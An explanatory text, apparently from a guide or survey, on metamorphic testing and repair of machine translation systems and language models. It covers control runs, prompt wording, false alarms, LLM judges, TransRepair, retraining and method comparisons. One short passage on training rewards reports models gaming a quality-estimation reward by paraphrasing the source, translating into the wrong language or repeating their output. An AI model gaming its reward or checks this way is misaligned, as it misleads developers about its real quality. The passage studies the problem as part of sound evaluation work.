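The table doesn't show which of the 50 conflicts are due to the edit. To check a single pair, the tester has to translate both sentences several times. Suppose the system translates "policies" as insurance policies in all five runs of the original and as political ones in all five runs of the changed sentence. There are 252 ways to divide ten translations into two groups of five, and only two of them separate the meanings completely, so chance would produce this result 0.8% of the time. With three runs of each sentence, the figure is two in 20, or 10%, which is too high to attribute the difference to the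 edit. If both sentences produce a mixture of the two meanings, the system has a fault because it translates the word inconsistently, but the edit is probably irrelevant.

*Compared to What?* (2026) uses the same kind of shuffling test on language models that answer medical triage questions. Because it runs several tests, it also uses a stricter significance threshold, as a tester with hundreds of pairs would have to. The paper adds a second control, paraphrasing the input. Some edits had more effect than repeating the question but no more than a paraphrase did, so the model was reacting to new wording in general. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to attribute a conflict to a person's gender, but not much to someone looking for translation errors.

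The control should use the same sentences as the test. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise repeats each of 150 fixed AI-agent tasks five times, so that differences between tasks aren't mistaken for random variation. The paper also cautions that noise measured at the steadiest setting doesn't guarantee the same level of noise in ordinary use. A tester who wants to know what users will see should run the control at the users' settings.

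### The instruction given to a language model

The wording of an instruction can affect the number of false alarms, even when both sentences get the same instruction. Schmidtová and colleagues took four instructions that teams had used at WMT in 2024 and added mistakes like those made by learners and hurried users. Spelling mistakes harmed translation most, especially phonetic ones like "Tranzlate thees". Simple or clumsy phrasing had little effect, and it helped with one instruction.

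The researchers read the output and found that each model's translations stayed fairly stable, but the text around them changed. The models added introductions, copies of the source, alternative translations or comments on the misspelled instruction. Gemini 2.0 Flash often added the pronunciation of its Chinese translations, even when the instruction contained no mistakes. GPT-4o mini was the exception, since its lower scores more often reflected worse translations.

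If one output includes an introduction and the other doesn't, a test that compares them could easily raise a false alarm. Short instructions were generally more robust. With one that was little more than "Translate this from" one language to the other, there was no link between the amount of misspelling and translation quality.

Models also sometimes translated into the wrong language. An automatic quality score may not reveal this, because COMET can give a high score to a Russian translation when the user asked for Ukrainian. A language identification program should therefore check both outputs before any other comparison, since two outputs in the wrong language may still agree perfectly.

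The best instruction for one model was sometimes the worst for another, so a tester who compares models with a single instruction may be measuring how well the instruction suits each model.

### LLMORPH and its false alarms

The 2025 study of language models by Cho and colleagues covered question answering, sentiment analysis, identifying how named things are related, and judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the causes of its false alarms apply to translation too. Overall, 18% of the tests broke the relation they checked. The rate ranged from almost zero to 80% depending on the relation, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for the open model Hermes 2.

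The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input sentence. For example, a relation that allowed misspellings turned "capital" into "apitpul" but still required the same answer. Errors in comparing the outputs caused many of the others. In question answering, 31% of false alarms arose because the comparison counted "unknown" and a longer answer with the same meaning as different. This did not happen in the task with only three possible answers. Translation is closer to question answering because its output is free text.

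Rerunning the tests doesn't remove these false alarms. Of the violations the researchers judged genuine, 21% recurred in all ten runs. So did 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad changed sentence, because the sentence was just as bad every time, and at most 11% of those caused by the comparison. A tester who keeps only the conflicts that recur in every run will therefore collect many bad test sentences, and should check the inputs first.

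*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes the tool used in the study, which others can extend by adding a task and its instruction. By default, the tool treats two texts as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8 and as different if it is at most 0.4. The researchers chose these thresholds on a trial sample to keep 75% of the genuine violations. Between 0% and 70% of the reports they checked were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task.

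Anyone adding translation to LLMORPH should choose a similarity model that works in the target language and set new thresholds. They should also consider naming a different model to write the changed sentences, because LLMORPH uses the model under test by default. If that model misinterprets a word, the changed sentence may reflect the same error.

### Language models as judges

LLMORPH can also use a language model to compare the translations. Such a model can take both source sentences and both translations as input and recognise synonyms, moved clauses and reversed roles without a parser or an alignment program, but it is difficult to know when its judgments are reliable.

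Schmidtová and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to score single translations, using an instruction that had worked well in earlier research for ranking whole systems. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.16 with human scores. A ranking of systems averages over hundreds of sentences, so many of the model's mistakes cancel out. A metamorphic test needs a decision about one pair, so mistakes can't be averaged out this way. The result probably understates what the model could do, since the researchers gave it a zero whenever it didn't present its score in the right format. GPT-4o mini is also a small model from 2024, and a stronger one may do much better.

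Wang and colleagues did not use language models as judges in their evaluation because they tend to score text written by language models higher. This bias should matter less when both translations come from the same system. A bigger concern is that the judge and the translator may make the same mistakes. If one model does both jobs and translates "policies" in the political sense, as *zhengce*, it may also score that translation as correct.

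A tester can measure a judge's reliability on pairs with known answers. To make these pairs, the tester can edit one of two matching translations. Deleting a word or changing a number creates a real conflict, while replacing a word with a synonym creates a harmless difference. The tester should also present each pair in both orders, since the verdict should not depend on which translation comes first.

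Even a good judge will raise many false alarms if real conflicts are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs conflict, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will report 45 real conflicts and 95 false ones, a precision of 32%. If a comparison that needs less computation first narrows the pairs to a set in which half really conflict, the same judge's precision rises to 90%, provided the two don't make the same mistakes.

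## Using the changed sentences to repair a translation

When two translations conflict, one may show how to correct the other. In the 2019 example about research, Google's Chinese translations had female students doing "a lot" of research and male students doing "very good" research. The second translation contains the right wording for the first.

TransRepair can make this kind of correction without changing the model, so both developers and people without access to the model can use it. In ordinary software, a failed test leads a developer to the faulty code, but a mistranslation can't be traced to a particular piece of code. Terragni points out that its cause may lie among billions of parameters.

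### TransRepair's repair step by step

After the test has flagged a sentence, TransRepair makes up to 16 changed sentences from it, each with one word replaced, and has the system translate them. It then does the following:

1. It ranks the translations of the original and the changed sentences.
2. If the original's own translation comes first, it leaves that translation alone. Otherwise, it takes the translation at the top.
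3. It uses word alignment to find the translation of the replacement word, and puts the translation of the original word in its place.
4. It rejects the result if a number is aligned with something that isn't a number. For other words, it also rejects the result if a parser finds that the swap changed the sentence's structure.
5. After a rejection, it tries the next translation in the ranking.

TransRepair then repairs the translation of the changed sentence that failed the test. This time the new translation must also be consistent with the repaired translation of the original sentence.

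Sun and colleagues tried two ways of ranking the translations. Grey-box repair uses the probability that the model gave each translation, which a provider may not reveal. Black-box repair needs only the translations and ranks each one by its average similarity to all the others.

To see how black-box ranking works, suppose TransRepair replaces "female" with "male" and then with "young", and Google writes "very good" both times. With the shared-sequence measure from TransRepair's test, counted in Chinese characters, the similarities are:

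| Subject | Translation of "good" | Similarity to the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female students | "a lot" | 0.83, 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Male students | "very good" | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Young students | "very good" | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.84 |

The "male" translation ranks first. Word alignment links "male" to *nan* and "female" to *nü*, so TransRepair replaces *nan* with *nü*. The sentence structure stays the same, and the new translation correctly describes the female students' research as very good.

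TransRepair takes the word it puts back from the faulty translation, so a repair can correct only mistakes outside the replaced word. If it had replaced "good" with "great" instead, it would have put "a lot" back into the sentence, unless the structure check stopped it. Other successful repairs restored a missing "one of" in a sentence about 41 call buttons and corrected a headline in which Canadian police had killed "my supporters" instead of "IS supporters".

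### Why consistency improved more than quality

Black-box repair fixed 28% of the inconsistencies in Google's translations and 19% of those in the research Transformer's. Grey-box repair fixed 30% of the Transformer's. These figures count a pair of translations as fixed if it passes the automatic consistency test.

Two of the researchers also judged the repairs themselves, using the 298 pairs they had already labelled for each system. "Acceptability" here means how good a translation is by itself:

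| | Google, black-box | Transformer, black-box | Transformer, grey-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs flagged | 113 | 136 | 136 |
| Pairs that the repair changed | 39 | 27 | 58 |
| Consistency improved | 33 | 24 | 51 |
| Consistency worsened | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Translations more acceptable | 22 | 15 | 30 |
| Translations less acceptable | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Consistency improved in 87% of the 124 changed pairs and worsened in 2%. Acceptability improved in only 27% of the translations and worsened in 8%.

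The gap exists mainly because TransRepair is designed to make translations consistent. If two correct translations use different words for "not yet", making them match removes the inconsistency but doesn't help someone who reads only one of them. Sun and colleagues also found that the repair sometimes made translations more consistent but lower in quality.

The two percentages also have different bases, because the researchers judged consistency once per pair but acceptability separately for each of the pair's two translations. If only one translation in every pair was faulty, a perfect repair would score 100% for consistency and 50% for acceptability. The 67 improved translations come from between 35 and 67 of the 124 pairs, or 28% to 54%, which is still well below 87%.

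On Google, repair improved the translations of ten of the 39 original sentences and worsened six, only a small net gain for someone who wants just the original sentence translated. Most of the clear benefit went to the changed sentences, where 12 translations improved and two got worse. Because so many repairs were harmful, it would be safer to show the new translation to a reviewer than to replace the old one automatically.

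### When most of the translations are wrong

Black-box repair favors the translation most similar to the others, so it can preserve an error that several translations share. Suppose Google had also written "a lot" for the young students. The two faulty translations would then average 0.86 for similarity and the correct one 0.83. TransRepair would keep "a lot" for the female students and might rewrite the translation about the male students to match. If it did, the pair would pass the consistency test even though both translations were wrong.

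Ranking by probability doesn't remove this risk, because a model can assign a high probability to a mistranslation. In the trial, grey-box repair changed more than twice as many of the Transformer's pairs as black-box repair did, but 9% of the resulting translations were worse, compared with 4% for black-box repair.

If every changed sentence leads to the same mistake, the tool has no correct wording to copy. A different kind of change might produce it. In the film review, for example, Google translated "affecting" correctly only after STP had removed "similarly". But a shortened sentence lacks part of the original, so the tool would have to move the corrected word into the longer translation, which is harder than swapping one word back.

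### The cost per sentence and CAT's repair

On the researchers' computers, TransRepair took about one second to test a sentence and just under three more to repair it. If a service charges for each translation, the number of requests may matter more than the time. TransRepair uses up to five changed sentences for the test and 16 for the repair, so one flagged sentence can require 22 translations, including the original. Using four changed sentences for the repair instead of 16 reduces that total to 10. With four, grey-box repair still fixed 490 of the Transformer's inconsistencies, compared with 583 with 16.

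CAT also repairs translations without retraining the model. Its better-fitting replacement words should help both testing and repair, because a changed sentence with an ill-fitting phrase such as "a sort spirit" is a poor source of correct wording. Sun and colleagues report that CAT fixed "twice more bugs than TransRepair", which could mean two or three times as many. CAT also found about 2.3 times as many bugs. If it fixed twice as many, it repaired a slightly smaller share of the bugs it found than TransRepair did, and it fixed more because it found more. Each repair took 1.92 seconds, compared with 1.34 for TransRepair.

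### Rewording the source and keeping the better translation

More recent work uses a language model to reword the whole source sentence without changing its meaning, so the new translation can replace the old one as it stands, without word alignment.

*Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models* uses a quality estimation model, *QE*, to choose between them. The system keeps the translation of the reworded sentence *x′* if

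*QE*(*x′*, *f*(*x′*)) > *QE*(*x*, *f*(*x*)).

In translation from English into German, Russian and Chinese, the reworded version did better in 70% to 78% of cases. Average quality, measured with reference translations, rose by 0.024 to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This rule compares each translation with the sentence it was translated from, so it can't detect a rewording that changed the meaning. With one paraphrasing tool, the estimated quality of the German translations rose from 0.893 to 0.904, but the score that also used reference translations fell from 0.898 to 0.838. Scoring both translations against the original sentence, as Peters and Martins did for typos, would avoid this problem.

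*Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* also trains the rewording model. The reward is how much the new translation improves on the old one, with both scored against the original source and a reference. Before this training, a small Qwen model's paraphrases lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 from 49.2 to 43.9 out of 100. After training, they raised it from 49.2 to 50.0. Across six translation models, rewording raised scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points. Each sentence needs one rewording and one translation, far fewer than TransRepair's 22.

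The training reward and the main test score came from two versions of the same scoring model, so the rewording model might have learned only to raise that model's scores without improving the translations. The researchers therefore added a language model as an independent judge, and it also preferred the new translations for all six systems.

### Retraining a model on its detected failures

None of these repairs changes the model, so it can make the same mistake in the next sentence. A provider's fastest remedy is to store the correct translation and return it whenever the same text appears, but this fixes only that text. He et al. recommend training the model further on the corrected sentences. They estimate that this takes a few minutes for several hundred corrections, while retraining from scratch can take days. The further training isn't guaranteed to remove every error.

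Xie and colleagues used this approach to test whether their word-closure comparison helps with repair. They ran 200 pairs of sentences through mBART, half from English to Chinese and half the other way. People read the reported violations and corrected the real errors, and the researchers trained the model on the corrections:

| | Earlier tools' comparisons | Word closures |
|---|---|---|
| Errors confirmed | 37 | 44 |
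| Errors repaired | 34 | 42 |
| Time spent labelling | 27 minutes | 14 minutes |

The repair rates are 92% and 95%, but the difference means little because only three errors remained in one case and two in the other. The saving in labelling time is more useful. Annotators had fewer false alarms to read, and the tool showed them which words conflicted. On a general test set, BLEU fell by less than 0.0065.

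As in the experiment with Purity, the result leaves open whether the model would translate similar sentences better.

Adding ordinary training data may not help much either. Sun and colleagues trained their Transformer on different shares of its data and found no downward trend in inconsistency between 70% and 100%.

Training a model on examples of a particular weakness can reduce that weakness. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025) describes models trained further on sentences with grammatical mistakes, then tested on separate clean and faulty sentences. Before this training, mistakes in articles such as "a" and "the" lowered NLLB's COMET score for English-to-Spanish translation by 0.74 points. Afterwards, they lowered it by 0.01, and quality on clean text did not suffer. Training on clean sentences also raised scores but didn't make the model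 more robust. Mistakes in prepositions still caused a significant loss after the model had trained on them.

Retraining can also do harm that doesn't show up in a general quality score. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that language models trained further on translated sentence pairs lose some of their advantages over older translation systems. The losses grew with the amount of training data, even while general translation quality continued to improve. Mixing single-language text into the training data preserved these advantages. So the stable BLEU scores after training on corrections from Purity and from Xie and colleagues don't rule out damage.

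### Using the test as a training reward

Developers can avoid labelling altogether by rewarding a model for passing the test. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and receives a higher reward the closer the result is to the original. The method requires no translated text, which makes it attractive for languages that have little of it.

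But, as in the round-trip test, a model could get a perfect score by copying the English. *Mending the Holes* (2026) shows that models exploit such gaps. When their only reward was a quality estimation score, some learned to paraphrase the source instead of translating it, or to translate it into the wrong language. Another repeated its own translation, probably because the scoring model treated the second copy as a reference.

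Consistency would be even easier to exploit if it were the only reward. A model could satisfy any relation that requires matching translations by giving the same Chinese sentence for every input. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models on the relations between their answers, includes the safer option of adding consistency as a second term to the ordinary training objective, which rewards correct answers.

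After such training, the developer should test the model on new sentences and with a perturbation not used in the training. Suppose a model trained on word replacements now has half as many violations when the tester replaces words, but as many as before when the tester removes optional phrases. The model has probably learned to keep its wording steady when one word changes. People still need to read its translations of ordinary text to find out whether they have improved.

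## Comparing the methods on equal terms

SIT had an accuracy of 69.5% on Google Translate when He and colleagues tested it, but a precision of only 39.0% when Xie and colleagues tested it on the same service in 2023. The two groups defined a correct report differently, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that SIT got worse. He and colleagues counted a report as correct if it contained any translation error, while Xie and colleagues counted it only if the two translations actually broke the metamorphic relation. For example, if Google left "on campus" out of both translations and SIT reported the pair because of a harmless difference in structure, the report would be correct under the first definition but a false alarm under the second.

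### Why published figures cannot be ranked

These are some of the precision figures for Google's translations from English into Chinese:

| Study | A report is correct if | SIT | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trials, 2019 and 2020 | It contains any translation error | 69.5% | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | It contains any translation error | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| Xie and colleagues | The translations break the relation | 39.0% | 44.1% |

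The first two rows use the same definition, so the definition can't be the only reason for the differences. The choice of sentences also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 79% of SIT's reports for Google contained an error on the 200 CNN sentences from SIT's first trial, but only 45% did on the other 1,000 sentences, although the same group of students judged both. For Bing, the figure fell from 80% to 52%. One likely reason is that SIT reports the changed version whose translation differs most, and it had about 20 versions to choose from for each sentence from the first trial but only about six for each of the others.

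The studies also count different things: issues for SIT, reported pairs for Purity, and distinct faulty translations for STP's headline totals. Converting one count into another requires the original data.

### Five methods with the same readers

Xie and colleagues removed several of these differences. They took 600 English sentences from news articles and 600 Chinese sentences from news commentary. They generated one changed sentence per original with each of five methods (SIT, CAT, Purity, CIT and PatInv). After discarding unsuitable sentences by hand, they collected translations from Google, Bing and Youdao on 28 February 2023.

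One of the researchers and a graduate student then labelled every pair, including those that no tool had reported, so the study could measure recall. They worked separately, then settled their disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The researchers checked each set of pairs twice, once with the method's own comparison and once with their word closures. The F1 ranges below cover the three services:

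| Method that changed the sentence | Pairs into Chinese | Own comparison | Word closures | Pairs into English | Own comparison | Word closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIT | 175 | 38–50% | 68–72% | 318 | 41–47% | 64–69% |
| CAT | 576 | 49–54% | 68–72% | 583 | 53% | 61–67% |
| Purity | 456 | 57–63% | 69–70% | 444 | 33–54% | 65–73% |
| CIT | 572 | 46–58% | 67–72% | 593 | 41–44% | 67–76% |
| PatInv | 274 | 0% | 67–71% | 102 | 0% | 68–75% |

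Word closures had the higher F1 in all 30 comparisons. The paper reports an average gain of 29.9 percentage points, but PatInv's zeros account for much of that. Without PatInv, the average is 20 points.

Purity's results depended heavily on the direction of translation. Its F1 was the highest of the five older methods compared when Bing and Youdao were translating into Chinese, but only 33% when Google was translating into English, where 95 of its 123 reports were false alarms.

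A method with a higher F1 doesn't always find more conflicts. CAT's own comparison caught 65 of the 79 conflicts in Google's English translations, while word closures caught 48. But it raised 103 false alarms, and word closures raised 30. A tester who wants to miss as few conflicts as possible might accept checking the extra false alarms.

Word closures were much better than CAT at showing which words were responsible for the conflicts. The researchers checked this on pairs that both comparisons had correctly reported. In Google's Chinese translations, CAT marked 76 of the 122 responsible words and 233 others. Word closures marked 104 of the 122 and 19 others.

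### How uncertain the scores are

SIT's result on Google's Chinese translations shows how little data lies behind some of these scores:

| | Real conflict | No real conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIT reported the pair | 16 | 25 | 41 |
| SIT passed the pair | 17 | 117 | 134 |
| **Total** | **33** | **142** | **175** |

Precision is 16 ÷ 41 = 39.0%, and recall is 16 ÷ 33 = 48.5%. F1 can be calculated directly from the counts:

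F1 = 2 × 16 ÷ (2 × 16 + 25 + 17) = 43.2%.

For comparison, a useless test that reported all 175 pairs would have an F1 of 32%.

SIT's 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54% for precision and from 33% to 65% for recall. F1 depends only on the 58 pairs that SIT either reported or should have reported. SIT correctly reported 16 of them, which gives an F1 interval of about 30% to 57%. CAT's 49% and Purity's 57% on Google both fall within that interval, so the trial doesn't establish that SIT is the weakest of the three.

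The interval for word closures on the same 175 pairs is about 59% to 82%, so their advantage over SIT's own comparison is unlikely to be due to chance.

### What the trial's design favors

Removing unsuitable sentences by hand helped SIT. Only 175 usable pairs remained from 600 English sentences, compared with 576 for CAT. In ordinary use, a tester would have to remove the unsuitable sentences or deal with the false alarms they cause. The F1 scores are therefore better evidence about ways of comparing translations than about how much work each complete method would take.

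All the tuned scores are probably somewhat higher than a tester would get on new text. For SIT, CAT and Purity, the researchers tried many thresholds and kept those with the highest F1 on these same pairs. They chose the thresholds for word closures in the same way, with a separate one for each kind of change and each direction.

However, limiting each original to one changed sentence put SIT at a disadvantage, because SIT could no longer pick the most suspicious of several.

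PatInv's zero is the most misleading result. The services translated the old and new words differently in every pair, as PatInv requires, so it reported nothing. The conflicts counted as misses, including 51 in Google's translations into Chinese, were all in words it doesn't check.

It also had only 274 changed sentences in which to find errors. In 2020, Gupta and colleagues got 182 genuine reports from Google's Chinese translations of about 24,000 changed sentences. At that rate, 274 would produce about two.

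### Giving each method the same number of translations

Starting from the same original sentences doesn't make the amount of work equal, because one method may make two changed sentences where another makes 50. *Towards Effectively Testing Machine Translation Systems from White Box Perspectives* compares methods after a fixed number of tests instead. Its researchers used an open English-to-Chinese model, which they had trained further on about 2.5 million sentence pairs. They introduced two ways of choosing which word to replace, both of which need information from inside the model:

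- GRI estimates how strongly each source word affects the model's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. It picks the words with the strongest effect.
- WALI finds the output words that the model was least sure of and picks the source words that they translate.

The table compares these with CAT's own choice of words. All three used CAT's method to find replacements:

| Choice of word | Reports after 6,000 tests | Tests needed for 3,000 reports | Precision in a hand-checked sample |
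|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 2,982 | 6,036 | 74% |
| GRI | 3,252 | 5,586 | 76% |
| WALI | 3,568 | 5,032 | 76% |

WALI produced 20% more reports than CAT from the same number of tests, with about the same precision.

One test sentence contained the phrase "nearly collapsed eight years ago". CAT replaced "eight" with other numbers, which did not expose an error. WALI replaced "ago" with "back", and the Chinese translation of "collapsed" changed from a word for the breakdown of a system to a word for the fall of a building.

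The advantage depends on finding a suitable replacement. When the researchers used TransRepair's fixed list of word pairs, they could replace only 3,194 of the 18,387 words that GRI had picked. The share of tests that led to a report rose only from 46% to 49% with GRI, and not at all with WALI. GRI did better with SIT's replacements, producing 164 reports from 1,081 tests on the political sentences, compared with SIT's 143 from 1,635.

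#### More reports can mean worse tests

The researchers also had Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, write changed sentences. When they let it choose which word to replace, 451 of 500 tests on the business sentences led to a report. When they told it which word to replace, 318 of 463 tests led to a report with GRI's choices and 353 of 479 with WALI's.

Letting Llama 3 choose produced the most reports, but the researchers blame the extra reports on unwanted changes. Llama 3 sometimes changed more than three words or altered the structure of the sentence.

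#### Why a better translator makes the test look worse

CAT's F1 was 85% in this trial, compared with 49% on Google in the trial by Xie and colleagues. The counts help to explain the difference:

| CAT's results into Chinese | Open model | Google, February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a real conflict | 148 of 370 (40%) | 76 of 576 (13%) |
| Real conflicts reported | 145 of 148 (98%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |
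| Harmless pairs reported | 50 of 222 (23%) | 69 of 500 (14%) |
| Precision | 74% | 41% |

CAT wrongly reported a smaller share of the harmless pairs on Google, but its precision there was much lower because Google had fewer conflicts to find. Its lower recall may be due to subtler conflicts or differences in how the two teams labelled the pairs.

As translation systems improve, the same test will tend to look less precise. A study should therefore also report what share of harmless pairs the test flags, which depends less on how often the system makes mistakes.

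### How much the methods overlap

Zhang and colleagues ran six methods on the same 1,200 English sentences. They mixed the reports together so that the students judging them didn't know which method had produced each report. The students' agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.93.

The paper reports that five of the methods (SIT, PatInv, Purity, CAT and STP) together found 14,837 distinct faulty translations by Google and Bing, but only 818 of these (about 6%) were found by more than one method. The overlap is small mainly because the methods mostly tested different sentences, as in the Purity trial.

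The original sentences allow a fairer comparison, because all the methods start from them. STP found 604 of the roughly 830 originals that Google mistranslated, and CAT found 483. Both methods must therefore have found at least 250 of the same sentences, which is more than half of CAT's total.

The methods also needed very different numbers of translations. These are the results for Google, with STP at its most sensitive setting:

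| Method | Changed sentences | Distinct faulty translations found | Found per 100 translations | Share of faulty originals found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP | 11,400 | 5,073 | 40 | 73% |
| CAT | 5,998 | 1,745 | 24 | 58% |
| Purity | 2,313 | 445 | 13 | 19% |
| SIT | 10,413 | 230 | 2 | 12% |
| PatInv | 61,679 | 520 | 0.8 | 2% |

The figures per 100 translations include the translations of the 1,200 originals. TransRepair is missing because the paper's counts for it are inconsistent. For one set of 100 sentences, the paper lists 32 changed sentences but 107 reported pairs.

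STP found almost three times as many faulty translations as CAT, but less than twice as many relative to the number of translations each method used. STP also requires more reading because it reports about six pairs for each distinct faulty translation, compared with 1.5 for CAT.

Zhang and colleagues compared STP's precision on Google at a threshold of 6 (80.9%) with CAT's (61.1%), but did not make CAT's threshold stricter. STP at its lowest threshold was only slightly more precise than CAT. It would be fairer to adjust both thresholds until the methods produced the same number of reports, then compare precision.

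The overlap also depends on what counts as the same error. *Towards Effectively Testing Machine Translation Systems from White Box Perspectives* treats reports as different bugs if they came from replacing different words, even though the replacements may expose the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues count two faulty translations as the same only if they match exactly, so a mistake that recurs in ten shortened sentences can count ten times.

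To decide whether a second method is worth adding, a tester should group both methods' reports by the source word or phrase that the system mistranslated. The number of groups that contain only the second method's reports shows how much that method adds.

### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | Errors it can detect | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word, compare structure (SIT) | Lost or misplaced parts that change the grammar | Wrong words with the same grammatical role; swapped subject and object |
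| Replace a word, compare wording (TransRepair, CAT) | Omissions and changed words elsewhere in the sentence | Errors in the replaced word |
| Extract a phrase or remove optional parts (Purity, STP) | Words missing from the longer translation; words that neighbouring text causes the system to misread | Words missing from the shorter translation; words added to the longer one |
| Add an optional part, compare structure (CIT) | Grammar that changes when the sentence gets longer | Omissions in the shorter translation; wrong words with the same role |
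| Change the meaning, expect a different translation (PatInv) | Changed words that the system ignores | Most errors in unchanged words |
| Translate into another language and back (SemMT) | Lost negations and changed quantities | Pairs of errors that cancel out |
| Reword the sentence | Poor handling of rare wordings, idioms or typos | Errors that occur with both wordings |
| Check a known item (templates, SALTED) | Wrong numbers, units or currencies, even if the system always makes the same mistake | Errors outside the item |
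| Edit the sentence and its reference together (BTPGBT) | Errors anywhere in the sentence | Small errors that barely affect the quality score |

Word closures can catch some of these misses, such as wrong words for SIT and CIT, and omissions from the shorter translation for Purity.

The types of error found in practice also differ. Omissions made up 29% of the errors in SIT's top-ranked reports for Google and 41% of those that STP found. The two trials used different sentences and took place years apart, so the methods may not account for the whole difference.

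### Comparing two translation systems

The system with fewer reports is not necessarily the better one. Xie and colleagues' labels for translation into Chinese show why:

| | Google | Bing | Youdao |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's 576 pairs: reported by CAT | 116 | 51 | 105 |
| CAT's 576 pairs: real conflicts | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| All 2,053 pairs from the five methods: real conflicts | 333 | 274 | 342 |

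CAT reported more than twice as many pairs for Google as for Bing, but the two had almost the same number of real conflicts. Youdao had the fewest real conflicts in CAT's pairs but the most across all five kinds of change. The results also depend on the direction of translation. For translation into English, Google had 301 real conflicts and Bing had 300.

These are results from 2023, so they can't show which service is better now. A tester can make a new comparison as follows:

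1. Choose the original sentences from the kind of text that users translate. Make the changed sentences and discard bad ones before looking at any translations.
2. Give both systems exactly the same pairs, on the same day and at the settings that users will have. If a system returns no translation, count this as a failure instead of dropping the pair.
3. Do a control run for each system, because one may vary more at random than the other.
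4. Use the same comparison method and threshold for both systems. Set the threshold on separate sentences.
5. Hide the systems' names from the people who label the pairs, and have them read pairs that passed as well as those that the tool reported.
6. Count the pairs on which only one system has a real conflict.

The changed sentences must not favor either system. If GRI or WALI picks words using information from inside system A, the changes will probably disrupt A more than system B. A language model that writes the changed sentences may also have an advantage when it translates them, so it should not be one of the systems in the comparison.

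Reading the pairs that passed matters because the tool may miss more conflicts for one system than for the other. CAT missed 39 of Bing's 72 real conflicts and 29 of Google's 76. If there are too many pairs to read, the tester can group them into those reported for both systems, for A only, for B only and for neither. People then read a random sample from each group, and the tester scales each sample's results up to the size of its group.

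Suppose people label all 500 pairs in a comparison, with these results:

| | B has a conflict | B has no conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a conflict | 40 | 36 | 76 |
| A has no conflict | 18 | 406 | 424 |
| **Total** | **58** | **442** | **500** |

A has conflicts in 15.2% of pairs and B in 11.6%, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. As with a control run, the comparison depends on the 54 pairs where only one system has a conflict. That system is A in 36 pairs and B in 18, and a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 to 6.5 points.

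Using the same pairs makes the comparison more sensitive. If the systems had translated two separate sets of 500 pairs with the same totals, a difference this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs from the same original may all fail because of one difficult phrase. If several pairs share an original, the tester should use only one of them, or calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of originals, each with all its pairs.

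A published comparison should give enough detail for others to repeat it. Zheng and colleagues recorded how each study in their survey changed the inputs and checked the outputs, and which models, datasets and metrics it used. For translation services, it is just as important to report the date and the threshold.

Even a clear result shows only which system is more consistent, because a mistake repeated in both translations doesn't count as a conflict. To find out which system translates better, people also need to judge the translations of the original sentences, again without knowing which system produced them.
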